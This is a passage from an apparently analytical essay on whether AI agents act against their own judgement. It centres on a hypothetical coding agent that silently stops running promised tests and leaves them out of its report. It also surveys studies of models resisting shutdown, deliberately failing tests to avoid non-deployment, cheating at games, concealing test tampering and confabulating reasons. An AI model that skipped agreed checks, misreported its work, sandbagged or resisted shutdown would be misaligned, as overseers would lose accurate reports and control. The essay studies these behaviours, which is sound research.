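In *The Seeds of Scheming*, Yang (2025) tries to measure akrasia directly with the Akrasia Benchmark, a set of 132 questions drawn from simple facts, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Yang asks a model each question plainly, then reworded, then again after about 250 tokens of filler. In a fourth condition, temptation, the prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer, for instance by claiming that many people say the capital of France is London, or by asking, "It's not Paris, is it?" Yang counts only the questions the model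 answered correctly when asked plainly, and calls any later wrong answer an akratic slip.

The table gives the share of answers that stayed correct. The ranges cover four ways of sampling the model's output.

| Model | Reworded question | After a distraction | Under temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83–0.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.96–0.97 |

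All three models gave more wrong answers under temptation than after a distraction, so random variation and distance from the question do not explain the difference. But these are small, older models, and Yang describes the method as preliminary and "way too simplistic". Larger models were better at resisting claims about what many people say, but slightly worse at handling the negative question.

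More importantly, the benchmark doesn't test for a resolution. A model that says the capital of France is Paris has only answered a question, not formed an intention to keep giving that answer under pressure.

The benchmark also does not establish what the model judges when it gives the wrong answer. It may have come to believe the suggestion, misread the question, or gone along with the user while still believing that the answer was Paris. Only the last resembles akrasia, and the model would also have to judge that it should say "Paris". Agolli similarly argues that models that abandon an answer when a user pushes back are not believing something against their own judgement, because they have given up the belief. Yang describes akrasia as an "involuntary epistemic error", but Davidson's definition requires the akratic agent to act intentionally.

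Yang also asked 11 models whether they thought scheming was the best course of action, all things considered, and all of them said no. OpenAI had found that some of these models behaved in ways consistent with scheming in controlled tests, so Yang infers that they act against their better judgement.

This question improves on METR's by asking for the model's own overall judgement. But Yang asked it in the abstract, outside the situations where the models had misbehaved. A person who says on Monday that lying is wrong and lies on Friday may have changed their mind, made an exception or not thought of what they said as a lie. Neither METR nor Yang recorded a model's judgement about a particular action at the time it acted.

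### Whether a model endorses anything

Someone might object that better questions would not help, because a language model does not endorse the norms it states. On this view, it produces sentences that state norms, and it separately tends to act in certain ways. When the two don't match, the model has not acted against its judgement, because the sentences never expressed one.

METR's discussion of training gives this some support. Developers train models to score highly on some tasks and use other methods to train them to follow instructions. METR thinks its evaluations probably resemble the first kind of training more closely. A model might therefore learn to state norms in one setting and pursue scores in another, with little connection between the two.

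The functional reply is that whether a system judges something depends on what its internal state does, not on whether it has a human mind. Agolli develops this reply for belief. He accepts that contradictory outputs prove little. For example, a model might say that a piece of software is vulnerable and then, given a different prompt, say that its analysis doesn't justify this conclusion. For these outputs to express conflicting attitudes of one agent, each attitude must play a continuing role in the agent's activity. The belief that the software is vulnerable has to serve as a premise in further reasoning and guide what the agent does. The judgement that the analysis doesn't justify this belief has to govern how the agent reports and qualifies the conclusion, and whether it asks for verification.

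Agolli also proposes a test, which he calls double dissociation. Suppose an outside reviewer has warned the agent that its reasoning is probably faulty. Researchers would first manipulate the internal signal that leads the agent to keep or abandon its conclusion. This should change whether the agent keeps the conclusion, but not its assessment of its own reasoning. Next, they would leave the signal alone and vary the reviewer's track record. This should change the self-assessment, but the agent should still keep conclusions for which the signal is strong. These results would be evidence that the agent has two attitudes with separate grounds, rather than one attitude that it expresses inconsistently. Agolli does not claim that any current system shows this pattern.

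The test could be adapted to action. If the coding agent endorses testing, its judgement should respond to reasons for testing, such as whether the tests catch serious faults. Its tendency to skip tests might respond to something else, such as how long they take. But finding this difference would not by itself answer the objection, because the objector already thinks that a model's statements about norms are separate from its tendency to act.

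The endorsement therefore also has to affect the migration. An agent that thinks it should test might list the modules it hasn't tested, look for a way to speed up the suite, or return to module 18 at the end. If its statements in favour of testing lead only to more statements of the same kind, the objector is right.

This makes akrasia especially hard to establish when the drift is unannounced. If the agent still endorsed its resolution, one of the clearest signs should be in its report, but the coding agent's report doesn't mention the tests. If the agent also kept no record of the gaps and never tried to fill them, there is little evidence that it still endorsed the resolution. People sometimes hide a lapse because they know they should have done better, and an agent might do the same, but the investigator would then need evidence of concealment as well as akrasia.

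### When the agent's judgement is the worse guide

A clear case of akrasia would not prove that the agent should have followed its judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Huckleberry Finn, who judges that he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but does not. Huck's judgement relied on the property rights of Jim's owner and ignored his own friendship with Jim. Some philosophers conclude that akratic action can be rational. Others reply that ignoring one's own conclusion is a fault in reasoning, even when the result is good.

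Agolli makes a similar case about belief, using an invented numerical example. An agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, and a reviewer warns that the reasoning behind each one is probably unsound. The reviewer is right about 900 of them. The agent has an internal signal that is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and only 45 of the 900 unsound ones, and it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. When the agent assesses itself, it can't use this signal and relies on a separate, fallible check.

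The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. However, the agent keeps 101 conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, and 57 of these are sound. Forcing the agent to follow its self-assessment would therefore discard more sound conclusions (57) than unsound ones (44). The self-assessment does badly on these cases because it conflicts with the signal, which is usually reliable.

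A coding agent might similarly skip running the tests because part of its processing has correctly detected that the suite does not cover module 18, while it still explicitly judges, from the general rule that one should test, that it should run them. The agent would then be akratic, but skipping the tests would leave it no worse off.

This goes beyond Agolli's argument, which is about what beliefs to keep, not what actions to take. He says no study has yet measured an internal signal of sound reasoning, and allows that self-assessment may deserve more authority over actions than over beliefs. An agent can reasonably keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, yet check it before reporting it or delay a step it can't undo. Running the test suite is this kind of check, so his argument does little to justify the coding agent's skipping it.

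A resolution also gives the agent a reason for caution that Agolli's example lacks. If the agent promised to test every module because it expected to be tempted to skip tests once the suite became slow, it has already identified an inclination it should not trust. Its reluctance to run a slow test at module 18 might reflect useful information about the suite, but the agent would also feel that reluctance, or act as if it did, if it were facing the temptation it predicted.

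## Behavioural tests that separate the explanations

An engineer who has saved the state of the migration at module 18 can rerun it from there, changing one thing each time. Forgetting, revision and akrasia predict different effects for some of these changes. Comparing the results is useful only once the engineer has ruled out several other causes.

### What to rule out first

The agent may never have adopted the plan, and may have run the first 17 tests out of habit. To check, the engineer can go back to the start, delete the promise just after the agent wrote it, and let the agent continue. If it still tests the first 17 modules, the promise probably didn't cause the testing.

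The agent may also have misunderstood the plan. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a case where misunderstanding seems to explain apparent defiance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. It immediately asked for the next problem in only 7% of 1,000 runs. When its instructions included an advance warning that it must allow the shutdown, the figure rose to 84%. Adding that the shutdown took precedence over everything else raised it to 100%. Telling the model that it would be wiped and replaced made no difference.

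One commenter on the post disputes the conclusion, suggesting that the model may have recognised that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but gave more weight to following an explicit order. A clearer instruction can resolve a conflict between goals as well as a misunderstanding, so better compliance doesn't prove that the model had misunderstood.

The case is stronger when the model's reasoning also shows confusion. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, studied DeepSeek R1, which often deliberately failed a maths test after reading that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In its reasoning traces, the model frequently puzzled over whether the user wanted it to fail. Deliberate failure fell from 60.5% to 4.2% with edits that made clear the user did not want it to fail.

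Ambiguity also explains some of the drift in the trading experiments. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini struggled to keep fully to its goal after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, but kept to it consistently once the prompt said that it had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. For the coding agent, "the full test suite" might mean every test for the module or every test for the program. The engineer should specify which at the start of a new migration, because clarifying it at module 18 would also remind the agent of the rule.

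Perhaps the agent couldn't run the tests. To check whether it could, the engineer can restore the files as they were at module 18 and run the command with the agent's permissions and time limits. But an agent that can run the tests once may still be unable to keep running them for 40 modules. *Push Your Agent*, which measures whether agents keep going until they complete a required number of items, reports that Claude Code and Codex solved many tasks with 50 items but succeeded in only 3 of 9 attempts per condition with 100. A poor record on long tasks doesn't rule out forgetting, because an agent might stop short when it has forgotten the target.

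### Forks from a saved point

The remaining possibility is chance. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same agent in the same situation may test in one run and move on without testing in another. A single migration shows only that the agent departed once. The engineer can estimate how often it would depart by using forks, which are new runs started from a saved point in an earlier run, with either one thing changed or nothing.

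Here the saved point should come after the agent's last edit to module 18 and before it writes anything about what to do next. Each fork must restore the program's files as well as the context. If the agent skips the test in 14 of 20 unchanged forks, the original departure was not a rare outcome, and 70% is the baseline for judging any change. This baseline is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. With 70 departures in 100 forks, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%. If the forks continue to the closing report, the engineer can also count how often the agent fails to mention the skipped tests.

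Researchers choose very different numbers of forks. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) treats each stretch of reasoning as one draw from many possible ones and samples 16 continuations from each saved point, while *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) samples 100. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses forks to train software engineering agents, by default creates only one at each of four decision points per run. That may be enough for training, but a single fork at module 18 would give the engineer only one more event.

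The rate also depends on where the forks start. Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2.5 a number-guessing task in which it could cheat by reading the file that contained the answer. It cheated in 6 of 99 runs, but when they restarted one of those six from the end of its first paragraph of reasoning, it cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. Similarly, the coding agent might skip the test in almost every fork from module 18 because of something unusual that happened at module 12.

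The engineer can find such a turning point by comparing departure rates before and after each action. Gerson and Aditya did this in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, where models played tic-tac-toe against a strong computer opponent and could cheat or pay points for a hint. They ran 20 forks from just before each action and 20 from just after it, and took the difference in rates as the action's effect. In one run where o3 cheated, the largest effect came from a failed attempt to read the opponent's code. The attempt gave o3 no information, yet made it more likely to cheat than to buy a hint.

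The method found no clear pattern in GPT-5. Gerson and Aditya warn that forks of a single run may not show whether an action matters in general or only in that unusual run, so the engineer should fork several migrations in which the testing stopped.

### Restating the goal

In some forks, a message at module 18 could read, "Plan: run the full test suite after every module." If the agent had forgotten the plan, this reminder should usually restore testing, just as restoring the missing rule restored compliance in Chen's experiment. If the agent had considered and rejected the plan, the reminder should have less effect. An akratic agent already has the plan in mind, so the reminder might or might not help.

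Other forks should contain neutral text of the same length, because any interruption might change what the agent does. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, made this comparison with Qwen3-8B, a small model that had to number the records in a ledger as it processed them. When irrelevant text preceded every record, the model made counting errors in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. Adding a reminder of the last correct number before each record reduced this to none. When neutral text of the same length was added instead, the model miscounted in 19 runs.

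A single reminder was much less reliable. Serval gave one after the first error in each of 15 runs. In five runs the count never recovered. In eight it stayed correct for at least five steps, but in four of those it later went wrong again. The model tended to continue from the wrong numbers in its own earlier answers. An agent that keeps skipping tests after one reminder may therefore still be copying its recent steps, so the engineer should also try repeating the reminder. Too much repetition can do harm, though. When Serval repeated all the rules before every record, the model made mistakes recognising duplicate records within the first 25 steps of every run.

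A successful reminder doesn't settle which explanation is correct either. It can restore a forgotten goal, but it can also strengthen a weak resolution, as when a dieter puts back the cake because a friend has mentioned the diet. If the agent had revised its plan, the reminder may give it a reason to change back by indicating that the user cares more about the tests than the agent had assumed.

Even a plain restatement may carry this kind of signal. In more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found that the models' behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

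The engineer can reduce this confound by varying the source of the reminder. A reminder from software that automatically displays the agent's own task list gives the agent little evidence of what the user wants. If the agent resumes testing only when the user sends the reminder, it was probably responding to the user's wishes and not just recovering a forgotten plan.

The agent's reasoning trace would be a poor place for the reminder. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into models' reasoning to discourage them from blackmailing someone in a simulated scenario, but most had little effect. Sentences the model had generated itself at the same point, expressing similar doubts or objections, had much larger effects. The handwritten sentences often fit badly with the surrounding text, and the models ignored them or soon overrode them. A reminder could fail for the same reason even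 if the agent had forgotten the plan. METR put its added instructions in o3's prompt, so their failure to stop most of its cheating is better evidence against simple forgetting.

### Changing the reasons for the plan

The engineer can also vary the strength of the reasons for testing. Before module 18, the agent might read a note about a similar migration. In half of the forks, the note says that the test suite caught four faults that compiling had missed, and in the other half that it caught none. Both notes mention the tests, so a difference between the two groups is unlikely to come only from being reminded of them.

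If the agent switched to compiling because it thought compiling would catch the same faults, it should test more often after the first note. A weak-willed agent already believes it should test, so a better reason may strengthen that belief without changing what it does. If the agent forgot the plan, the note's contents should make little difference, unless reading about the tests reminds the agent of its promise and it then weighs the evidence.

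Aditya and Gerson used this approach to separate two possible reasons for a deception. DeepSeek R1 found a note, apparently from an earlier instance of itself, in which that instance said it had made a test too easy in order to hinder the use of AI in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs, but in only 7.4% when the note attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer. If R1 had been concerned only about weapons, who did the tampering should have made little difference. Aditya and Gerson conclude that R1 was trying to be consistent with what it took to be its own earlier decision.

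Removing a reason may have no visible effect if others remain. In another of their experiments, Kimi K2.5 was improving a company's funding email when it learned that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed its concerns to investors in 65% of runs. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden reduced this only to 59%. But after the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same move reduced disclosure from 19% to 3%. If the coding agent dropped the tests because they were slow and had found no faults, refuting one of these reasons might not make it resume testing. The engineer should therefore change the reasons together as well as separately.

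Rationalisation of the kind Holton describes is harder to classify. If the coding agent was tempted to skip the slow test suite and so came to believe that compiling is enough, refuting that belief may only lead it to find another excuse. The agent has revised its plan, but its conduct would hardly respond to better reasons, so it would look akratic on this behavioural test.

### Changing the attraction of departing

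If the agent is weak-willed, making the departure more tempting should make it more frequent, even when the reasons for testing stay the same. Gerson and Aditya came close to this design by varying the price of a hint in a game where a win earned ten points and a loss deducted one. They ran each model 20 times at each price. As the price rose, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro bought fewer hints and cheated more. At 11 points, when a hint could not improve the final score even if it led to a win, these models almost never bought one, while three weaker models often did.

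This is poor evidence of akrasia, because a higher price is also a better reason not to buy a hint. The models may have been acting on their judgement, and Gerson and Aditya describe the models' behaviour as a cost-benefit analysis. A slow test suite has the same problem, since the time it takes can be a good reason to stop using it.

The engineer can weaken that reason by telling the agent at the start that the computer is free all weekend and that delays do no harm. Some forks would have a suite that takes forty seconds and others one that takes forty minutes. Both suites should print the same amount of output, so that the slower one doesn't add more text after the promise. If the agent departs from the promise more often with the slower suite, a sensible concern about time is probably not the cause. This result would still not distinguish akrasia from a revision brought on by temptation.

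The suite should actually run slowly, because telling the agent that it is slow may not have the same effect. Gerson and Aditya found that o3 cheated more after losing a practice game than after winning one. Merely telling it that it had won or lost made little difference.

### Inspecting lists, files and later steps

The engineer can learn something from the original run without forking it. If the agent revised its plan, the to-do list might now contain "compile each module" instead of "run the full test suite", and the later steps should match. If the agent forgot, the old entry is likely to remain, and nothing in the later steps is likely to replace it. The entry may also remain if the agent showed weakness of will, perhaps with a note of the modules it still had to test.

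The main weakness of this evidence is that agents may not keep their lists up to date. A stale entry could mean that the agent forgot the plan, or that it revised the plan without editing the list. An agent may also tick off a test it never ran, so the engineer has to check the list against the commands it ran. The agent's later steps are usually better evidence than the list, because compiling every module takes work, while an outdated entry can remain simply because the agent didn't remove it.

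| Test | If the agent forgot | If it revised its plan | If it was akratic | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the goal neutrally | Testing usually resumes | Testing seldom resumes | Testing may resume | The reminder may strengthen resolve or signal what the user wants |
| Change the reasons for testing | Little change | Testing becomes more or less frequent with the reasons | Judgement changes more than conduct | The agent may be rationalising |
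| Make departing more attractive, with the reasons fixed | Little change | Little change, unless temptation alters its judgement | Departures increase | The cost of testing may also be a reason to stop |
| Inspect lists, files and later steps | The old plan remains and nothing replaces it | Records and actions fit a new plan | The old plan remains, perhaps with gaps noted | The agent may not update its records |

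### A worked example

Suppose the engineer finds that a reminder restores testing, the to-do list still shows the testing step, and the agent skips testing more often when the tests run slowly. The table below starts from equal probabilities for the three explanations. Each figure in brackets is an invented likelihood of the result if that explanation is correct.

| | Forgetting | Revision | Akrasia |
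|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A reminder restores testing | 53% (0.9) | 18% (0.3) | 29% (0.5) |
| The to-do list still shows the step | 64% (0.8) | 5% (0.2) | 31% (0.7) |
| Departures rise when tests run slowly | 32% (0.2) | 7% (0.5) | 62% (0.8) |

After the first result, the probability of forgetting is 0.9 divided by 1.7, the sum of the three likelihoods, which gives 53%. For each later result, the engineer multiplies the current probabilities by the new likelihoods and rescales them to add up to 100%. (The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) After two results, forgetting is the most likely explanation by a wide margin, but after the third, akrasia is almost twice as likely as forgetting.

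The multiplication assumes that the results are independent given each explanation. Among agents that forgot, for example, those that respond to a reminder must be no more likely than the others to depart when the tests are slow. This may well be false. Suppose slow tests print more output, and the agent forgot its promise because test output had crowded it out. Then a reminder would restore testing, and slow tests would cause more departures. If the likelihood of the third result under forgetting, given the first two, were 0.6 instead of 0.2, the final figures would be 58% for forgetting, 4% for revision and 38% for akrasia. Any value above about 0.39 would make forgetting the most likely explanation.

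The first two results may also overlap. If the to-do list added nothing to what the reminder had already shown, the engineer should leave out the second row. The final figures would then be 25%, 21% and 55%. Akrasia would still be the most likely explanation, but the engineer could no longer come close to ruling out revision.

Equal starting probabilities give akrasia more weight than the evidence supports, since nobody has clearly demonstrated it in an agent. Starting from 60% for forgetting, 30% for revision and 10% for akrasia, the original likelihoods would give 70%, 7% and 23%. The calculation also assumes that one of the three explanations is right, so it doesn't apply if the agent misunderstood the plan or couldn't run the tests.

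### Varying memory load and temptation separately

A better experiment would vary memory load and temptation independently, so that the engineer could measure some of these likelihoods. Four groups of forks would cover each combination of little or much irrelevant text before module 18 and a fast or slow suite that prints the same output. If extra text increases departures whatever the suite's speed, that favours forgetting. If the slow suite increases departures even when there is little text, that favours akrasia or a revision brought on by temptation. If the slow suite increases departures only when there is a lot of text, temptation might be overriding a weakened goal, and neither forgetting nor akrasia alone would explain the result.

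None of the experiments on agents discussed so far has done this. Arike and colleagues came closest, varying both the length of the profit phase and the pressure on the trading agent. But only their repeated-token test separated distance from imitation, and it always included pressure to pursue the other goal, so it can't show whether distance has a different effect without that pressure.

Other studies varied only one of the two at a time. Serval disrupted the model's count without giving it any reason to miscount, and states that the experiment does not measure intent or goals. Gerson and Aditya varied how disadvantageous the honest option was, but not how much the model had to keep track of. Yang's benchmark tested distraction and temptation in separate conditions. The human studies described earlier also dealt with one factor each. Duncan's work on goal neglect concerned the complexity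 of instructions, and Mischel's concerned whether children could see the reward.

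## Questioning the agent afterwards

The engineer could also ask the coding agent, "Why did you stop testing?" This takes seconds, and it is how people usually find out why someone dropped a plan. The agent will almost certainly answer, but how much weight the answer deserves depends on what the agent can draw on when it replies.

### Why an agent's own answer might carry weight

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people usually know what they are doing without observing themselves. A woman crossing the road to post a letter knows she is going to the postbox without watching her feet. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. To contrast it with an observer's knowledge, she imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping and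 changing the list would not correct it, but if the detective writes down "butter", the mistake is in the record.

The coding agent's promise to test every module is like the shopping list. If the agent skips a test, the mistake is in its work, not in the promise. But when the agent is at module 40 and uses the log to work out what it did earlier, it is in the detective's position, and its account can be wrong about what happened.

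Anscombe also held that an action is intentional if a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it. A person can reject the question by saying they weren't aware of doing the thing, but not by saying they did it "for no particular reason." If the coding agent replies, "I hadn't noticed that I'd stopped," it is denying that it skipped the tests intentionally. If the reply is true, both revision and akrasia are ruled out.

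Davidson objected that people can do something intentionally without knowing they are doing it. A man pressing hard on a stack of carbon paper may doubt that he is making ten legible copies, but if he succeeds, he has made them intentionally. The example suggests that people know better what they are trying to do than whether they are succeeding. Similarly, an agent that runs the wrong command could be right that it is trying to run the full test suite but mistakenly believe it has done so.

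Richard Moran gives a different account of this authority in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Someone asked whether she intends to finish a report normally answers by considering whether to finish it, not by searching her mind for an intention. When she replies, "Yes, I'll finish it," she commits herself to finishing it rather than merely describing a mental state. Moran contrasts her with a person who accepts her analyst's conclusion that she feels betrayed by her brother, although she doesn't think he has betrayed her. This person may be right about her feelings, but she reports them as she might report someone else's.

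On either account, an agent has much more authority about its present intentions than about the causes of a past lapse. It can decide whether it will test module 41, but a decision can't settle why it skipped module 18. People often remember what they were thinking when they did something, but memory doesn't have the same authority as a decision.

An answer can also create a commitment that did not exist before. Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. Back at the gaming table, he finds that his resolution is now only a fact about his past, and that it won't stop him from gambling unless he makes it again. The coding agent is in a similar position when it reads its old promise. If it replies, "Yes, every module should be tested, and I'll go back and do it," it may be making the resolution again, in which case the reply is not evidence that it endorsed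 testing at module 18.

### What the question does to the agent

Asking an agent "Why did you stop testing?" reminds it of the goal, as Yue's question reminded OpenClaw of her rule. The agent also learns from the question that it has departed from the goal, and may infer that someone is unhappy about this.

The reasoning that led to the lapse may no longer be available, because compaction removed it or the software does not keep reasoning traces from one turn to the next. The agent then has a record of its commands and their output, which shows that the suite was slow and had found no faults. "I stopped to save time" is a plausible inference from that record, but a colleague who had never worked on the migration could make it just as well.

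The agent may also apologise because an apology is the usual reply to a complaint. Its training text contains many exchanges in which people who are asked why they didn't do something apologise and say they should have. The agent could give that reply whether it had forgotten the tests, rejected them or never adopted them.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a simple demonstration of the general problem. A user asks a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and to reply only "DONE". After several turns of questions, the user asks what the number was, and the model answers "7". This answer does not show that the model chose 7 at the start. If the experimenter repeats the game with every output fixed except the final answer, different runs may give different numbers. The runs were in the same state before the last question, so none of them could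 already have chosen a number that the others had not.

Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or of a reason for one, as evidence that the choice or reason existed earlier. Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem, because asking the agent a question still adds text to the context, which changes the state that produces the answer.

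The argument shows only that the answer alone can't establish an earlier reason. The agent may still have had one. A secret number leaves no trace in the conversation, but the coding agent did something at module 18, and something in its processing led it to do that. The answers can also help detect a change in the agent. If the engineer asks forks from module 10 and forks from module 30 whether testing is worthwhile, and the two groups answer differently, then the agent's disposition to defend the tests has changed, even if neither group had considered the matter before being asked.

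### What each answer can establish

An agent that forgot the tests at module 18 didn't notice itself forgetting, because noticing would have brought the tests back to mind. It has to infer that it forgot from the promise and the missing test runs. People infer this too, although they may remember thinking about something else. If the coding agent says "I forgot", the answer shows that it can now recognise a gap between what it promised and what it did, but not that the promise had no influence at module 18. An agent that wanted to avoid blame would also have a reason to give this answer, because it is the most excusable of the three.

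"I changed my mind" is more specific and easier to check, because the agent's later commands should fit the new plan. The answer may accurately express the agent's present view that the tests aren't worth running, but the agent could have formed that view while answering, after reading that 17 runs had found nothing. The diagnosis depends on when the view changed, and the agent has no special authority about that.

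"I knew I should have" comes closest to a confession of weakness of will. But "should have" may express a judgement that the agent makes only now, after the user's question. Only "I knew" refers to module 18, and an agent that is apologising might say it just to be polite. If the agent means only that it knew what the user wanted, the answer is also compatible with the indifference that might explain o3's answers to METR. Even if the agent did judge at module 18 that it should test, it might have failed to do so because it lost track of that judgement a moment later.

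All three answers can be false without being lies. An agent that infers a motive from its log and states it confidently is confabulating, as people also do, but it is sincere in the sense that it isn't hiding a different account.

### How people explain their own behaviour

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

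Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by consulting general theories about what makes people act. Their main evidence was that observers who had only a description of the situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it. On this view, a person's explanation can still be right, but because the theory happens to fit and not because the person observed the cause.

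They accepted that a person knows better than observers what she was paying attention to and what she planned. On this view, a human programmer who skipped the tests could probably say whether they had crossed her mind, but she might be wrong about why she skipped them. An engineer should therefore ask an agent separately whether it considered the tests and why it skipped them, without assuming that it can answer the first question better than an observer could.

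Choice-blindness experiments show that people can invent reasons for a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen the face they were now holding, sometimes mentioning a feature, such as earrings, that only that face had.

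*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapts this design to 15 language models. Each model chose between two responses in 200 pairs. The next message either calmly attributed the opposite choice to the model, stated its real choice but urged it to reconsider, or stated its real choice without pressure. Comparing the first two conditions can distinguish a model that accepts a false account of its choice from one that just gives way to disagreement. The model's real answer stayed in its context, so it could detect the deception by rereading the conversation, which participants in the card trick could not do.

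### Words put in a model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model can do more than reread its earlier output when asked about it. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the answer for them (called prefilling), using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it typically replied that the word was an accident.

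A model could work out from the conversation alone that it had not chosen the prefilled answer "bread", because the word is a strange response to a sentence that has nothing to do with food. To rule out this explanation, Lindsey repeated the test but added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's internal states while it read the original sentence. The visible conversation was unchanged, but the model now often accepted the word as its own. As a control for the disturbance itself, Lindsey also added the pattern for some other word. Adding the "bread" pattern after the prefilled answer did not have the same effect. The model's judgement about whether the word was its own therefore depended partly on what its internal states had contained before the answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect of the models tested.

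The same experiment shows that a model can mix an accurate kind of self-report with invention. Once Opus 4.1 had accepted the word, it made up a reason why "bread" had come to mind, although Lindsey had supplied both the word and the impulse. Its answer to "Did you mean to?" depended on its earlier state, which the experiment had altered, but its answer to "Why?" was a confabulation. If the coding agent resembles Opus 4.1, "Did you mean to skip the test?" may be a better question than "Why did you skip it?"

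Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That dependence must run through the model's internals, not through its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state internally before describing it. An agent that reads its log and correctly reports that it ran no tests after module 17 meets the accuracy condition, but it fails the third condition because its report depends on its earlier output. The report is still useful to the engineer, who could also have read the log directly.

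In another of Lindsey's experiments, even the best models, Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named a concept added to their internal states only about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the experiment in large open-weight models, which could often tell that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify it, and made up the content. Macar and colleagues, also following up Lindsey's work, found that the ability was absent in models that had only learned to predict text and emerged in the later training that turns them into assistants. By analogy, an agent might correctly detect that something went wrong at module 18 and then give a false account of what it was.

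In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for the earlier state that models consult. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and paired each with a specific request, such as to describe haggis. After answering, the model had to report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. As a model reads a prompt, it stores internal states that it can use when writing later words. The researchers replaced the states stored for one request with those stored for its partner, without changing the visible text.

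In all eight pairs, this could make the model wrongly disown an answer it had written freely. The researchers also tried the reverse in five pairs where the model had correctly detected a prefill, replacing the stored states with ones that matched the prefilled topic. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict, which had been between 0.56 and 0.99, fell below 0.01 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth.

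The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer, so the model was comparing the answer with its stored intention only when it had to report. An agent that worked this way might depart from its intention without noticing, then recognise the departure as soon as someone asked. Its earlier silence would not mean it was hiding anything. This is a conjecture, because Asvin G. and Lindsey used short, simple requests and did not test agents, whose own text alternates with large amounts of tool output. An agent asked about its intentions after compaction would also have lost the stored states for the deleted text, as well as the text itself.

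### Agents that disown their work

When models judge longer records, much of what looks like self-knowledge comes from other sources. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took minor preferences that each model expressed consistently, such as between indie games and blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's side of the conversation. They then asked the model whether it had written everything on its side. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never denied authorship when it had written everything itself.

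The model's answer about whether it had written the inserted text often didn't match its behaviour. In 32% to 40% of trials, Opus 4.5 either said the text was its own but returned to its usual preference, or denied the text was its own but followed it anyway. Asking differently could also greatly increase detection. Under the most favourable conditions tested, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

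They then asked models about records of agents fixing software problems, which are closer to the migration. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim a successful run as their own than a failed one. Claude Opus 4.6 denied that almost any of the runs were its own, including most of its own successful ones. In one set of records, the software had left hidden formatting tags in the text. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it wasn't the author, and removing them changed how often models claimed the work.

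An engineer who wants to ask the coding agent whether it meant to skip the tests should ask before telling it whether the migrated program works. If the agent learns that the program failed, it may be more likely to treat the skipped tests as an accident or as someone else's doing.

Wang and colleagues also found that models asked only to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that someone had replaced part of it, even when they could detect the replacement if asked. This is more evidence that a model's silence doesn't reliably show what it could report.

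### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

Lindsey's method requires access to a model's internal states. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for self-knowledge by comparing two models' predictions. They trained one model to predict features of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the number it gave would be even. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model had learned about itself only from these examples, the second should have predicted the first model's responses just as well.

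Llama 3 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions changed accordingly, even though nobody had given it new facts about itself.

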